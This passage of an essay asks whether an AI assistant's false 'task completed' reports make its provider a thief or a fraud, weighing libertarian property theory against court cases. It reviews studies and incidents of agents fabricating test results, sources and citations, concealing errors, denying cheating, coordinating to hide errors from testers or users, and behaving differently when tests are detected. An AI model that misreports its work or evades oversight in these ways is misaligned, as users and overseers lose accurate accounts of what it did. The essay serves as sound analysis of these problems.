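The wording of a request also affected how often models left failures unreported. The researchers tested variations on three of the more deceptive models. When they stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2. An agent that may reply only "A", "B" or "C" has no permitted way to say that the file would not open. The freelancer set no such format, so her assistant could easily have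 reported that it had run no tests.

Explicit instructions to report problems and not to guess also reduced deception, from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% for Kimi-k2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. A user can protect herself to some extent by asking for honesty, but she can't rely on the word of an agent that still misleads her in a quarter to half of such cases.

In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks, according to *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026). One of its examples was a request to change code that did not exist. OpenAI warned that users might believe critical steps were complete when they were not. An OpenAI engineer who read this would know that some reports were false, but not that the freelancer's was one of them.

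Newer models misreport their work less often in their makers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test of "coding deception", which counts misleading statements in an agent's final reply, such as false reports that it completed an action, verified something or still has work running in the background. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, misreported four times as often as Astra when both models reasoned at maximum effort. In a revised version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September.

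Customers may see different rates, because OpenAI picked tasks that were likely to elicit dishonesty and left out the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage it. People who use Codex directly get those instructions. A deployer that builds on the model, like the web-hosting firm in the freelancer's alternative case, may have to write its own, and its customers may get less honest reports if it does not.

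Anthropic's figures also suggest a large improvement. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a guide to Fable 5's system card published by the firm Digital Applied (2026). The two models belong to different product lines, so the gap may reflect greater ability as well as training in honesty.

The web page *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises an Anthropic test that is even closer to the freelancer's case. The test includes requests that need a tool the model does not have. Earlier Claude models often wrote out a command and its result, as if they had run it. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in only 26% of these prompts. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 84.8%, typically by saying that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative.

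These tests all create a situation in which an honest assistant has to admit failure. To estimate behaviour in more ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending, and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Another model simulated the tools' responses.

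The monitor gave a grade of 1 or 2 to 13.62% of Astra's endings and 19.46% of those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave a grade of 3 or above to 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The grades cover 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including exceeding permissions, so 13.62% is not the rate of false reports. But many false completion reports probably fall in the lower grades, because OpenAI gives "overclaiming success" as an example of low-severity misbehaviour. Such a report might still have serious consequences for a freelancer who passed it on to a client.

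Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nolan about a case from real use. A user gave Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, 80 files to check and repair. It reported that it had dealt with all 80 and gave a full account of the work, but it had opened only 11. If the user had agreed to pay $1 per file checked, $69 of an $80 bill would have been for checks that never happened. This second-hand account illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show how often it occurs.

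Nolan also describes an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, a director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group. She concluded that the tool had become lazy, stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest option instead of the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Laurenzo's complaint is mostly about poor work rather than false reports.

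Laziness and false reports may still share a cause. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who graded models' answers in training preferred longer ones because they looked more thorough. Long answers cost more to produce, so developers then push models to be brief, and a model pushed too far does less than the user asked without saying so. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that training rewards answers that look complete more than answers that admit a gap. They add that often the only sign of a failure is a short error message, which an agent may treat as a minor obstacle. These explanations are plausible, but neither source tests them directly.

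The largest collection of complaints comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK research organisation. It searched the social media platform X for posts in which users described deceptive or disobedient assistants, and found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Common Dreams reports that some agents pretended to have finished tasks, produced figures from data they had never analysed or claimed to have fixed code that was still broken. One agent, CofounderGPT, repeatedly told a user that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard, then made up data to make the dashboard look right.

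Incidents were nearly five times as frequent at the end of the period as in October. Assistants did not necessarily misreport their work more often, because more people may have been using agents and a few widely shared posts may have encouraged others to complain. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents performed. The method also selects for false reports that users discovered and found striking enough to publish, so the freelancer's case would be missing if she had never noticed that the tests had not run.

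### Where an answer came from

A false statement about a source is easy to miss when the answer is correct. In another set of tasks, Guo and colleagues made the requested file unreadable and placed a similarly named file beside it that seemed to contain the answer. On average, agents used the second file without telling the user in 54% of tasks. Rates differed widely between models of the same period, with 90% for GLM-4.5 and 2.5% for Llama-3.1.

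In some of these tasks, the user asked for figures from a document marked "FINAL" or "OFFICIAL". The agent took them from the other file and presented them as coming from the official one. Both files existed and the agent did not invent the figures, but it still gave a false account of its work, because the user wanted to know what the official document contained.

OpenAI tested a simpler situation by giving a model a task that would normally require a web search, but no working search tool. It counted how often the final reply failed to mention that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In the revised test, it failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. The smallest model in the family improved less: GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. Customers using a cheaper model may therefore see less improvement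 than the comparison between the Sol models suggests.

An assistant that doesn't disclose that it skipped a search may still answer correctly from its training, without inventing a source. But a user who asked it to look something up will normally assume the answer came from a search. If she paid on condition that the assistant report only work it actually did, she would have a clear complaint if the reply said "I searched and found", and a weaker one if it just gave the answer.

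OpenAI has also published individual cases of invented sourcing. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that had to answer routine questions about earnings in a Californian county. When it could not find the figures, it made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source. A user who trusted the attribution would have had little reason to check the figures.

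In another case, an unreleased agent had to list lakes larger than 5 square kilometres and cite a web page. It found the right lakes but could not provide the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A user who clicked on the link would have found a page that matched the answer, but this check would have been worthless because the agent had written the page. A citation implies that the information comes from somewhere other than the assistant's reply, and here that was false.

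The Swedish business site Realtid's *Avslöjandet* adds that all six incidents OpenAI disclosed occurred during training or evaluation in the preceding six months. OpenAI stressed that these were individual cases that did not show how often such behaviour occurs. The incidents establish that recent models can produce false sourcing without being asked to, but they are little help in estimating a customer's chances of receiving it.

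Other errors involve real sources. OpenAI uses AI systems to review millions of conversations for misbehaviour. In one of its examples, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where the epicentre was, and the assistant gave a confident but inaccurate answer from out-of-date sources. If the assistant consulted those sources and reported them accurately, it made the kind of factual mistake that accuracy warnings cover.

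Real citations can also be of little use. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. In an exercise with scientific experts, the model cited literature only shallowly relevant to the point at issue. It is false to cite an unrelated paper as support for a claim, but researchers often disagree about whether a paper that touches on a claim supports it. Many weak citations therefore belong in Rothbard's fuzzy zone, and it would be hard to justify a demand for money with one.

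### What an assistant says about its own actions

When the freelancer noticed the missing log file, she asked the assistant about it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well asking works. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find a hidden string of characters while staying within stated limits. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went beyond those limits to get the answer. Every model it tested for this sometimes tried to cheat. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

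AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than 50% of the time. The second result does not mean that models denied their actions more than half the time, because a model could describe an attack accurately but call it permitted. That model is disagreeing about the rules, and AISI allows that it may have misunderstood them. A model that denies touching a system it attacked, by contrast, has given a false account of its actions.

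CyberScoop writes that the models deceive their own users, but AISI says that its use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. AISI's results still suggest that the assistant's answer about the log file is weak evidence either way, so the freelancer needs a record of the deletion that the assistant could not have altered.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found something similar when it examined Astra before release. In a simulated research project, the model had to label data accurately. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few Sol runs. When the instructions explained what harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

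When Apollo's testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. This resembles the freelancer's experience more closely than the false labels do, because she also received a false answer after asking directly. However, the 0.17% rate covers only the original falsification, not Astra's later answers about it.

Assistants sometimes admit what they did. Nolan describes a developer, Bruno Lemos, who said GPT-5.6 Sol had wiped his company's live database. The model later admitted it had deleted the data by mistake while running tests. Lemos's loss was much worse than a missing log file, but he had no complaint about a false denial.

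Common Dreams reports that Grok, xAI's assistant, told a user for months that her suggested edits to the company's online encyclopedia were in a queue for human review. It invented ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours. When she confronted it, it admitted that none of this was true. If she had been paying a monthly fee to get those edits published, she would have renewed several times because of the false statements.

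In the same collection, Google's Gemini used information about a user from his dealings with another AI service. When he asked how it knew, it falsely said it had inferred the information. A user can notice that a log file is missing, but would normally see no sign that an assistant had misreported its actions in this way. This user could challenge the answer only because he recognised the information.

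In one incident published by OpenAI, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol used summaries during training to tell later copies to hide errors. Realtid says the errors were to be hidden from the user, while Engadget says they were to be hidden from the testers. Hiding errors from testers could lead a provider to sell a product it wrongly believes to be honest, while hiding them from customers could directly affect what they pay for.

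OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an early method that trains a model to confess when it has broken an instruction or taken a shortcut. The method would help the freelancer only if the provider passed the confession on to her. If the provider withheld it, it would hold evidence that its customer had received a false report.

### From a measured rate to a customer's chances

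Most of these rates depend on another AI model's judgement, and small errors by that model can badly distort a low rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reports are false, and that an automated grader catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 true ones. It would flag 575 reports, so the measured rate would be nearly 6% when the real rate is 1%. If half of the 10,000 reports were false, the same grader would flag 4,250, so the measured rate would be 42.5% when the real rate is 50%. Grading errors are therefore a more serious problem for OpenAI's figure of 13.62% than for the very high rates that Guo and colleagues found.

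The direction of the error can also vary between studies. AISI adjusted its monitor to reduce false alarms and compared it with cases people had identified by hand. It expects that the monitor missed some attempts, so it treats its results as a lower bound. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 judged every model, including itself.

A subtler weakness of OpenAI's simulation is that its monitor looked for misbehaviour partly in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The same system card says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the fall in flags, from 19.46% to 13.62%, may therefore have occurred because the monitor had less evidence. The coding-deception test is less affected by this problem because it checks the final reply for false statements, and it also found a large improvement. The improvement is probably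 real, but its size is uncertain.

A model may also behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this recognition in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer of the more serious flags than Sol, so expressed awareness does not explain that difference. Apollo found signs of awareness in 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum effort, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

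Anthropic's models also have this problem. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how they would behave in real use.

Tests that deliberately provoke failure probably overstate how often a typical customer receives a false report. But if assistants behave better when a situation looks like a test, the results would understate it. These errors may not cancel out. A customer's chances also depend heavily on which model she uses and what she asks it to do. If the work goes normally, the assistant has no failure to misreport. The freelancer's risk is greatest when something goes wrong and she can find out only from the assistant's report.

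Even an accurate rate of false reports would include honest mistakes. In one task that Guo and colleagues describe, an agent was looking for the dose of a drug. Its log read "Dose found: None", but it then gave the user a specific dose. An agent that had misread the file and reported the wrong dose would also have told the user something false, but its log would contain no sign that the dose was missing.

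## Whose knowledge makes a false report fraudulent

The agent that logged "Dose found: None" had the truth available when it gave the user a dose, but it did not have the user's money. Kinsella's thief is "knowingly in possession" of money that isn't his. Ethan fits this description because he makes the false statement, knows it is false and holds the money. With an assistant, the model makes the false statement and may know it is false, but the provider holds the money and has not read the statement.

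In the clearest case, the freelancer pays $40 for the tests on completion, on the condition that the tests described in the report were run. If they weren't, the $40 is still hers, but that doesn't settle whether the provider has stolen it.

The same gap can arise in a fruit business if Ethan's nephew fills the buckets, notices the rot and says nothing, and Ethan sells them in good faith. Karen still owns her $20, but Ethan doesn't know that and the nephew doesn't have the money. A libertarian could treat Ethan as knowing whatever his nephew knew, ask what Ethan knew about his buckets in general, or give Karen her money back regardless of what anybody knew. All three responses could also apply to the assistant, but the first works only if a model can know something.

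### Whether a model can lie

Many philosophers hold that a liar must believe that what he says is false and intend to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, doubt that language models track the truth well enough to lie. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar attends to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. A model is built to produce plausible text, so on their view its false statements are bullshit. If that is right about every false report, the model has no knowledge of the falsehood for the provider to inherit.

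Some evidence fits this view. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the cosine of a large number, sometimes claimed to have run a calculation. Anthropic's researchers found no sign of the calculation in the model's internal computation, though their tools capture only part of that computation and may have missed it. In another case the model correctly added 36 and 59, then explained that it had carried the one. It had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The researchers found nothing to suggest that the model had the true account available and withheld it, so its false explanation looks more like a mistake than a lie.

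Other false statements are harder to explain as indifference. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren and colleagues (2025) devised a test that separates lying from error. They first ask a model about a fact in neutral terms to get a baseline answer, then ask again in a setting that gives it a reason to answer differently. If the second answer contradicts the first, they count it as a lie. If the model gives the same wrong answer both times, they count it as an error. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and no model they tested was clearly honest under pressure more than 46% of the time.

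These results show that a model can assert something in one setting that it would deny in another. They are weaker evidence about the freelancer's assistant, because she put no pressure on it and because a model instructed to protect someone's reputation may be playing a role.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish honest from dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested it in more realistic situations, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. It should not have worked so well if the model had been equally indifferent to truth in both kinds of answer. However, the probe might be detecting the subject of deception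 rather than the act, and the researchers did not think it reliable enough to serve as a robust defence.

So models probably tell some falsehoods knowingly. We require little more to say that the nephew knew about the rot, since nobody asks what it felt like for him to see it.

Intention is harder, and some lawyers would settle it separately for each legal purpose. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and they do not think this requires making the system a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to trace culpability that they call a legal fiction. A fiction can sensibly allocate losses, but it is awkward for Kinsella, who had already rejected Rothbard's "implicit theft".

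### From the model to the provider

Suppose the model did know. The law generally treats a firm as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Otherwise an owner could profit from his staff's lies by making sure he never heard about them. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) apply similar reasoning to software and argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If the freelancer had hired a testing agency and one of its employees had invented the 40 results, hardly anyone would let the agency keep her $40 just because the manager didn't know.

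But the agency has to return the $40 because nobody ran the tests, and few people would call the manager a thief. Treating him as if he knew is a reasonable way to make the firm pay its debts, but Kinsella's account of theft depends on what the holder of the money really knows. The nephew's silence doesn't make Ethan a thief, and a model's inner state seems even less able to make thieves of a company's staff.

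In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a Chinese user's claim against the developer of an AI assistant that had given him false information. According to Sixth Tone, he had asked the assistant about university admissions in 2025. It invented a campus, insisted it existed when he objected, and finally said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that the court did not regard the assistant as a legal subject, so the assistant could not act as the company's agent and its promise did not express the company's intentions. The company would be liable only if it was itself at fault.

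A title-transfer theorist can easily accept that result, because a bare promise transfers nothing and the assistant had no authority to give away its provider's money. A test report is different because it is part of what the customer is buying, not an attempt to commit the provider to something.

English lawyers have reached a similar view of agency. In July 2026 a drafting group of barristers and solicitors published the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind courts but will probably influence them. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a company can be vicariously liable only for the wrongs of another legal person, and an AI tool isn't one. The company may still be liable for an employee who misuses the tool.

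Some courts do hold a company responsible for what its chatbot says. A Hamburg court found the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's false public claim that a German association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), an entry in an incident database. The case concerned the association's reputation. A company can be responsible for a statement without knowing it is false, and the decision, as the OECD entry describes it, did not depend on what Grok knew. Calling the provider a thief because of what the model knew therefore goes further than these lawyers and judges would.

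### What the programmer knew

A court can ask what the programmer knew instead of looking inside the program. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) did so in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Both sides traded by computer, and nobody knew about the sales as they happened. Quoine cancelled the sales and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had exploited their mistake.

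The majority held that the court should look at what B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of the mistake. He had put the prices in mainly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, so B2C2 won.

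Part of this reasoning would help the freelancer. The judges would have required Boonen to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. By analogy, an engineer who knows that a model invents test results need not have heard of the freelancer for that knowledge to count. The judges added that someone who learns of the problem later, and leaves the program running to profit from it, cannot rely on his earlier ignorance.

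The court could trace a trade back to an instruction because the programs were deterministic, meaning that they always produce the same output from the same input. But nobody instructed the assistant to write "All 40 tests passed." A provider that trains its model not to make false reports is hardly acting to exploit them, and most people who pay for test reports receive true ones. Under the court's test, the provider would probably escape liability even if it knew well that its assistant sometimes made false reports.

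### Two false reports in every hundred

Suppose a provider tests its assistant before launch and finds that 2 in 100 completion reports are false. It doesn't disclose this prominently, and it sells 10,000 test jobs at $40 each, for a total of $400,000. About 200 of the reports are false, so if every customer paid on the freelancer's condition, about $8,000 of that money never became the provider's. The provider knows this in general, nearly as surely as Ethan knows his apples are rotten, but it doesn't know which customers the money belongs to.

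A grocer could be in the same position. He has 100 sealed buckets of apples for sale at $20 each, and knows that two of them are rotten but not which two. By evening he has sold them all for $2,000, and $40 of that belongs to the customers who bought the rotten ones.

The grocer can defend himself by taking the sales one at a time. He can honestly say that Karen's $20 is very probably his, whereas Kinsella's thief knows that the money he has is Karen's. A pickpocket working a crowd doesn't know whose wallets he has, but he knows that none of them is his. The grocer doesn't know of any particular banknote in his till that it isn't his.

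This defence is weaker when applied to what the grocer says than to each payment he takes. When he tells all 100 customers that their apples are good, he knows before he takes their money that he is telling two of them something false. If I were one of those two, I would not want to have to accept that he had dealt honestly with me because he couldn't tell which customers they were.

How easily he could check also matters. If he could lift the lids in ten minutes and doesn't, he is choosing not to know. The Singapore Court of Appeal treats wilful blindness of this kind, "shutting one's eyes to the obvious", as actual knowledge. If he can't open a bucket without spoiling the fruit, he can still warn his customers.

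A provider can check some reports easily. A program could compare "All 40 tests passed" with the record of what ran, and stop the report if no test had run. Where no such record exists, a probe might help. Suppose that all 200 false reports were deceptive and that the probe performed as well as it did for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It would catch between 190 and 198 of them and wrongly flag 98 of the 9,800 true ones. About a third of the flagged reports would be true, but the provider would have fewer than 300 reports to review instead of 10,000. A provider that has such a tool but doesn't use it is in a worse position than one that has no way to tell which reports are false.

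The provider also knows more about some customers than the grocer does. If 2% of reports are false, a customer who receives 30 reports a month has about a 45% chance of getting at least one false report in a month, and a 99.9% chance over a year of 360 reports. A provider that sells her a year's subscription can therefore no longer claim not to know whether she will be affected. If it advertises to her that every report reflects work done, this looks like deceit at the time of sale, which can extend to a fee paid in advance. The calculation assumes that false reports are spread evenly, but they probably cluster in jobs that go wrong, so some customers would see none and others many.

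### Publishing the rate

Suppose the provider prints "About 2 in 100 completion reports are false" next to the price. A customer who reads this and pays cannot complain that the provider led her to expect only true reports. If she also agrees to bear the risk, all $400,000 belongs to the provider.

The figure alone doesn't show that she agreed to that, since she can know about a risk without agreeing to pay for it. The provider would have to say that customers pay for false reports too, and some would then look for another provider. A buyer who loses only the price of the job when a report is false might want 80 cents off the $40. If each false report hid a fault like the freelancer's, which cost $4,000 to repair, the average loss would be $80 a job, twice the price. That is a good reason to think customers would want to know the rate.

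Where the provider publishes the figure also matters. If it appears only in a long technical report, the typical customer won't learn of it, but her lawyer can use the report to prove that the provider knew. Publishing it there is still better than keeping it secret, since journalists and business customers may read the report, but it doesn't change what the freelancer agreed to.

### Once a customer complains

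The freelancer finds a record on her server showing that no test program ran that day. She sends it to the provider and asks for her $40 back. An employee reads her message, so someone at the company now knows about this particular report. If the $40 is hers and the provider refuses to return it, the provider becomes a thief, like Kinsella's debtor who can pay but won't, even if nobody originally lied to her.

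The employee may know the facts and still sincerely believe that the company owns the money. He might cite the no-refund clause and the accuracy warnings. For Kinsella, a thief must know that he lacks title, so a company whose lawyers honestly read the agreement differently from the freelancer is in a dispute about ownership. A court that sided with the freelancer would order the company to repay the $40 without finding that it had stolen anything. The company would clearly be committing theft only if it then refused to pay.

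The test is weak here because a company could avoid being guilty of fraud by relying on confident legal advice. Kinsella could require the belief to be reasonable, but he would then be treating people as thieves for not knowing something they should have known.

The provider may also have an assistant handle its refund requests. If the assistant rejects her claim and no employee sees it, then again nobody at the company knows the report was false. The charge of wilful blindness is stronger here than for the 2-in-100 rate, because she has sent the company the evidence and the company has arranged for nobody to look at it.

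By refunding everyone who complains, the grocer would repay nearly all the customers he owes, because they smell the rotten apples when they get home. The provider's customers may never find out that their reports were false. If 30 of the 200 notice and get their money back, the provider returns $1,200 and keeps $6,800. An honest provider would have to look for the other 170, at least where its own records make that practical.

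### If nobody needs to know

The simplest way to deal with the gap is to drop the question of knowledge. The tests never ran, so the condition failed and the provider owes the freelancer $40. As in the answer to Steiner, the provider's state of mind doesn't affect whose money it is. The freelancer would not have to prove what a model represented internally or what an engineer read in a test result.

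She could not call it fraud, and she would give up another $40 that Rothbard's rule that a thief pays double would have given her. That is a good trade for most customers. The main objection is that a provider that did everything it could to prevent false reports owes the same as one that knew about them and hoped nobody would notice.

The ordinary law of fraud treats those two separately. Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky (2006), in *The Place of Reliance in Fraud*, quote a New York decision that lists what a plaintiff must prove. The defendant must have misrepresented or omitted a material fact, known that what he said was false, and intended the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must have justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. The freelancer can show a false statement and a loss of $4,000. Her reliance was arguably justified, though the provider would cite its warnings. Knowledge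 and intent would be much harder for her to prove. She might not have to prove as much in England. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the Taskforce thinks a developer could be liable for deceit if it was reckless about whether the output was true and intended someone to believe it. The provider that sells its assistant without disclosing the 2% rate is closer to recklessness than to an intention to deceive, but a court might not find either.

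Goldberg and colleagues insist that reliance is more than a causal link. In one case they discuss, an art dealer allegedly lied to a couple about who had painted a picture. The wife's mother, who had not heard what the dealer said, paid the $15,000 bill as an anniversary present. She lost her fraud claim because nobody had deceived her. A company that pays for an assistant could lose for the same reason if only its employees read the assistant's reports.

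Kinsella's title-transfer theory could treat the mother better because it protects people's property, while fraud law, as Goldberg and colleagues see it, protects their decisions from misinformation. If the couple agreed to pay on the condition that the picture was genuine, the dealer took her $15,000 knowing that the condition had not been met, and it doesn't matter who heard the lie.

Negligent misrepresentation requires no knowledge of falsity. The best-known example involving a chatbot is the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page the chatbot linked to contradicted this. Air Canada refused the discount and denied liability for the chatbot's information.

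The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. He had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages. It did not ask whether the chatbot, or anyone at Air Canada, knew the answer was wrong.

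The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it tried to rely on. A provider that produced its disclaimers might do better. Kinsella would also object that people rely on what others say at their own risk. He could still reach much the same result, because if the airline offered tickets through a website that described a refund, the refund was arguably part of what Moffatt agreed to buy.

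Ayres and Balkin would extend this kind of objective standard to AI generally. They think the law should presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires knowledge or recklessness from a person, they would ask instead whether the people who designed and ran the program acted reasonably. They think legal rules depend on people's states of mind mainly to protect their liberty, for instance so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't silence them, and that a program has no liberty to protect.

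They apply this to defamation and copyright. It is less persuasive for theft, because whoever is accused of stealing the $40 would be a person or a company of people, who do have liberty to lose. An objective standard is a fair basis for making a provider pay for careless design, but it cannot show that anyone there knew the company was keeping a customer's money.

### Provider, deployer and user

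Now suppose the freelancer bought the tool from the web-hosting firm. She pays the firm $40 for the tests, and the firm pays the provider $10 for each completed test run. If both agreements depended on the tests having run, and nobody knew they hadn't run, the firm owes her $40 and the provider owes the firm $10. The provider owes her nothing, because it never received her money.

OpenAI's business terms make the customer solely responsible for evaluating output, and under terms like those the firm might have no claim to its $10. The firm would still owe the freelancer $40, because she never agreed to the provider's terms with the firm. The firm might answer that the falsehood came from someone else's model. The Singapore judges said that a contract between A and C stands if B's lie led A to accept C's offer and C neither knew of the lie nor took part in it. But the firm sold the assistant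 as its own product, so it is hard to describe as a bystander. In any case, the freelancer's claim rests on the missing tests, so it does not depend on who lied about them.

Each company's knowledge affects only its own debt. If the provider had warned the firm about the 2-in-100 rate and the firm had then advertised that "every test is verified", the firm would be in Ethan's position and could owe the freelancer $80 under Rothbard's rule. The provider would have deceived nobody. If the provider had instead lied to the firm about the rate, and the firm had repeated the lie in good faith, the provider might owe the firm $20, and the firm would owe the freelancer only her $40.

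In that last case, the law of fraud would give her another defendant. Goldberg and colleagues explain that someone who lies to one person can defraud a second who hears the lie from the first. If the firm went bankrupt, she might therefore be able to sue the provider directly. Under title-transfer theory, she could claim only against the firm that took her money, which would have nothing left to pay her. To sue the provider for fraud, she would still need to have heard its claim. Goldberg and colleagues also discuss homeowners who sued manufacturers for allegedly misleading builders and plumbers about a type of pipe. The homeowners lost because none of those statements had influenced their decision to buy.

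English law would probably also start with the deployer. Shoosmiths, a law firm, notes that an organisation may be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf or implies that the output is accurate. The developer's liability depends largely on what it could foresee. Freshfields, another firm, quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A provider that has measured false completion reports can hardly call them unforeseeable, although that would make it liable for careless harm, not theft.

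Suppose the freelancer charged the shop $60 for testing its database and honestly told the shop that all 40 tests had passed. If the shop paid on the same condition that she did, she is holding $60 that isn't hers and can recover only $40 of it from the firm. She has stolen nothing so far. But if she finds the server record, says nothing to the shop and keeps the $60, she is the one person in the chain who clearly meets Kinsella's test.

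## What changes when the user pays nothing

Suppose the freelancer had done the same job on the provider's free plan. The assistant ran no tests but reported 40 passes. She then told the shop that its database was sound, and rebuilding the records cost $4,000. The lie and the damage are the same as before, but the provider holds none of her money for her to reclaim.

Kinsella accepts this implication. He writes that "merely lying is not a rights violation", and a lie takes nothing if no property passes.

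Kinsella reaches this result even though he takes free arrangements as seriously as paid ones. Common-law courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return (called consideration), even if only a peppercorn. Kinsella rejects that requirement because an owner may give a thing away for any reason. If an owner gives his niece a toy, it becomes hers as fully as if she had bought it. But the provider doesn't give the freelancer any property. It lets her use its computers for a while, and if the assistant does less than she hoped, the provider has kept nothing of hers. In Kinsella's view, a promise of help would not bind the provider either, and she relies on the assistant's word at her own risk.

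Whoever gives something up sets the conditions, so on a free plan the provider is in Karen's position. If the freelancer gets free access by falsely claiming to be a student, she is using the provider's computers without its consent. The provider can wrong her in the same way only if she also gave something up, and she might point to several things.

### Data as payment

People often say that users of free services pay with their data. Kinsella (2022), in *Selling Does Not Imply Ownership, and Vice-Versa*, gives reasons to doubt that this is payment in the legal sense. Kinsella thinks people can own only things whose use they could come into conflict over, and that information is not one of them. On this view, someone who sells information transfers no title, like Karen's painter, so neither side transfers title when a user exchanges data for answers.

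Jan Narveson makes the related point, in a passage on the website C4SIF (2022), that someone who tells another person a fact does not stop knowing it. He finds this important but worries about how thinkers would earn a living if nobody credited them with something like ownership of their ideas.

Kinsella doesn't object when economists say that a worker "sells" his labour, because the word explains why he worked. In the same sense, "users pay with their data" may explain why a company offers a free plan, but it doesn't identify anything the company would have to give back. Suppose the freelancer let the provider train its models on her chats on condition that its reports were true. After the false report, the provider has copies on its own disks, and she still has everything she typed. If she had sent the chats on a memory stick under the same condition, she could demand the stick back, but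 she couldn't require the provider to discard the information that was on it.

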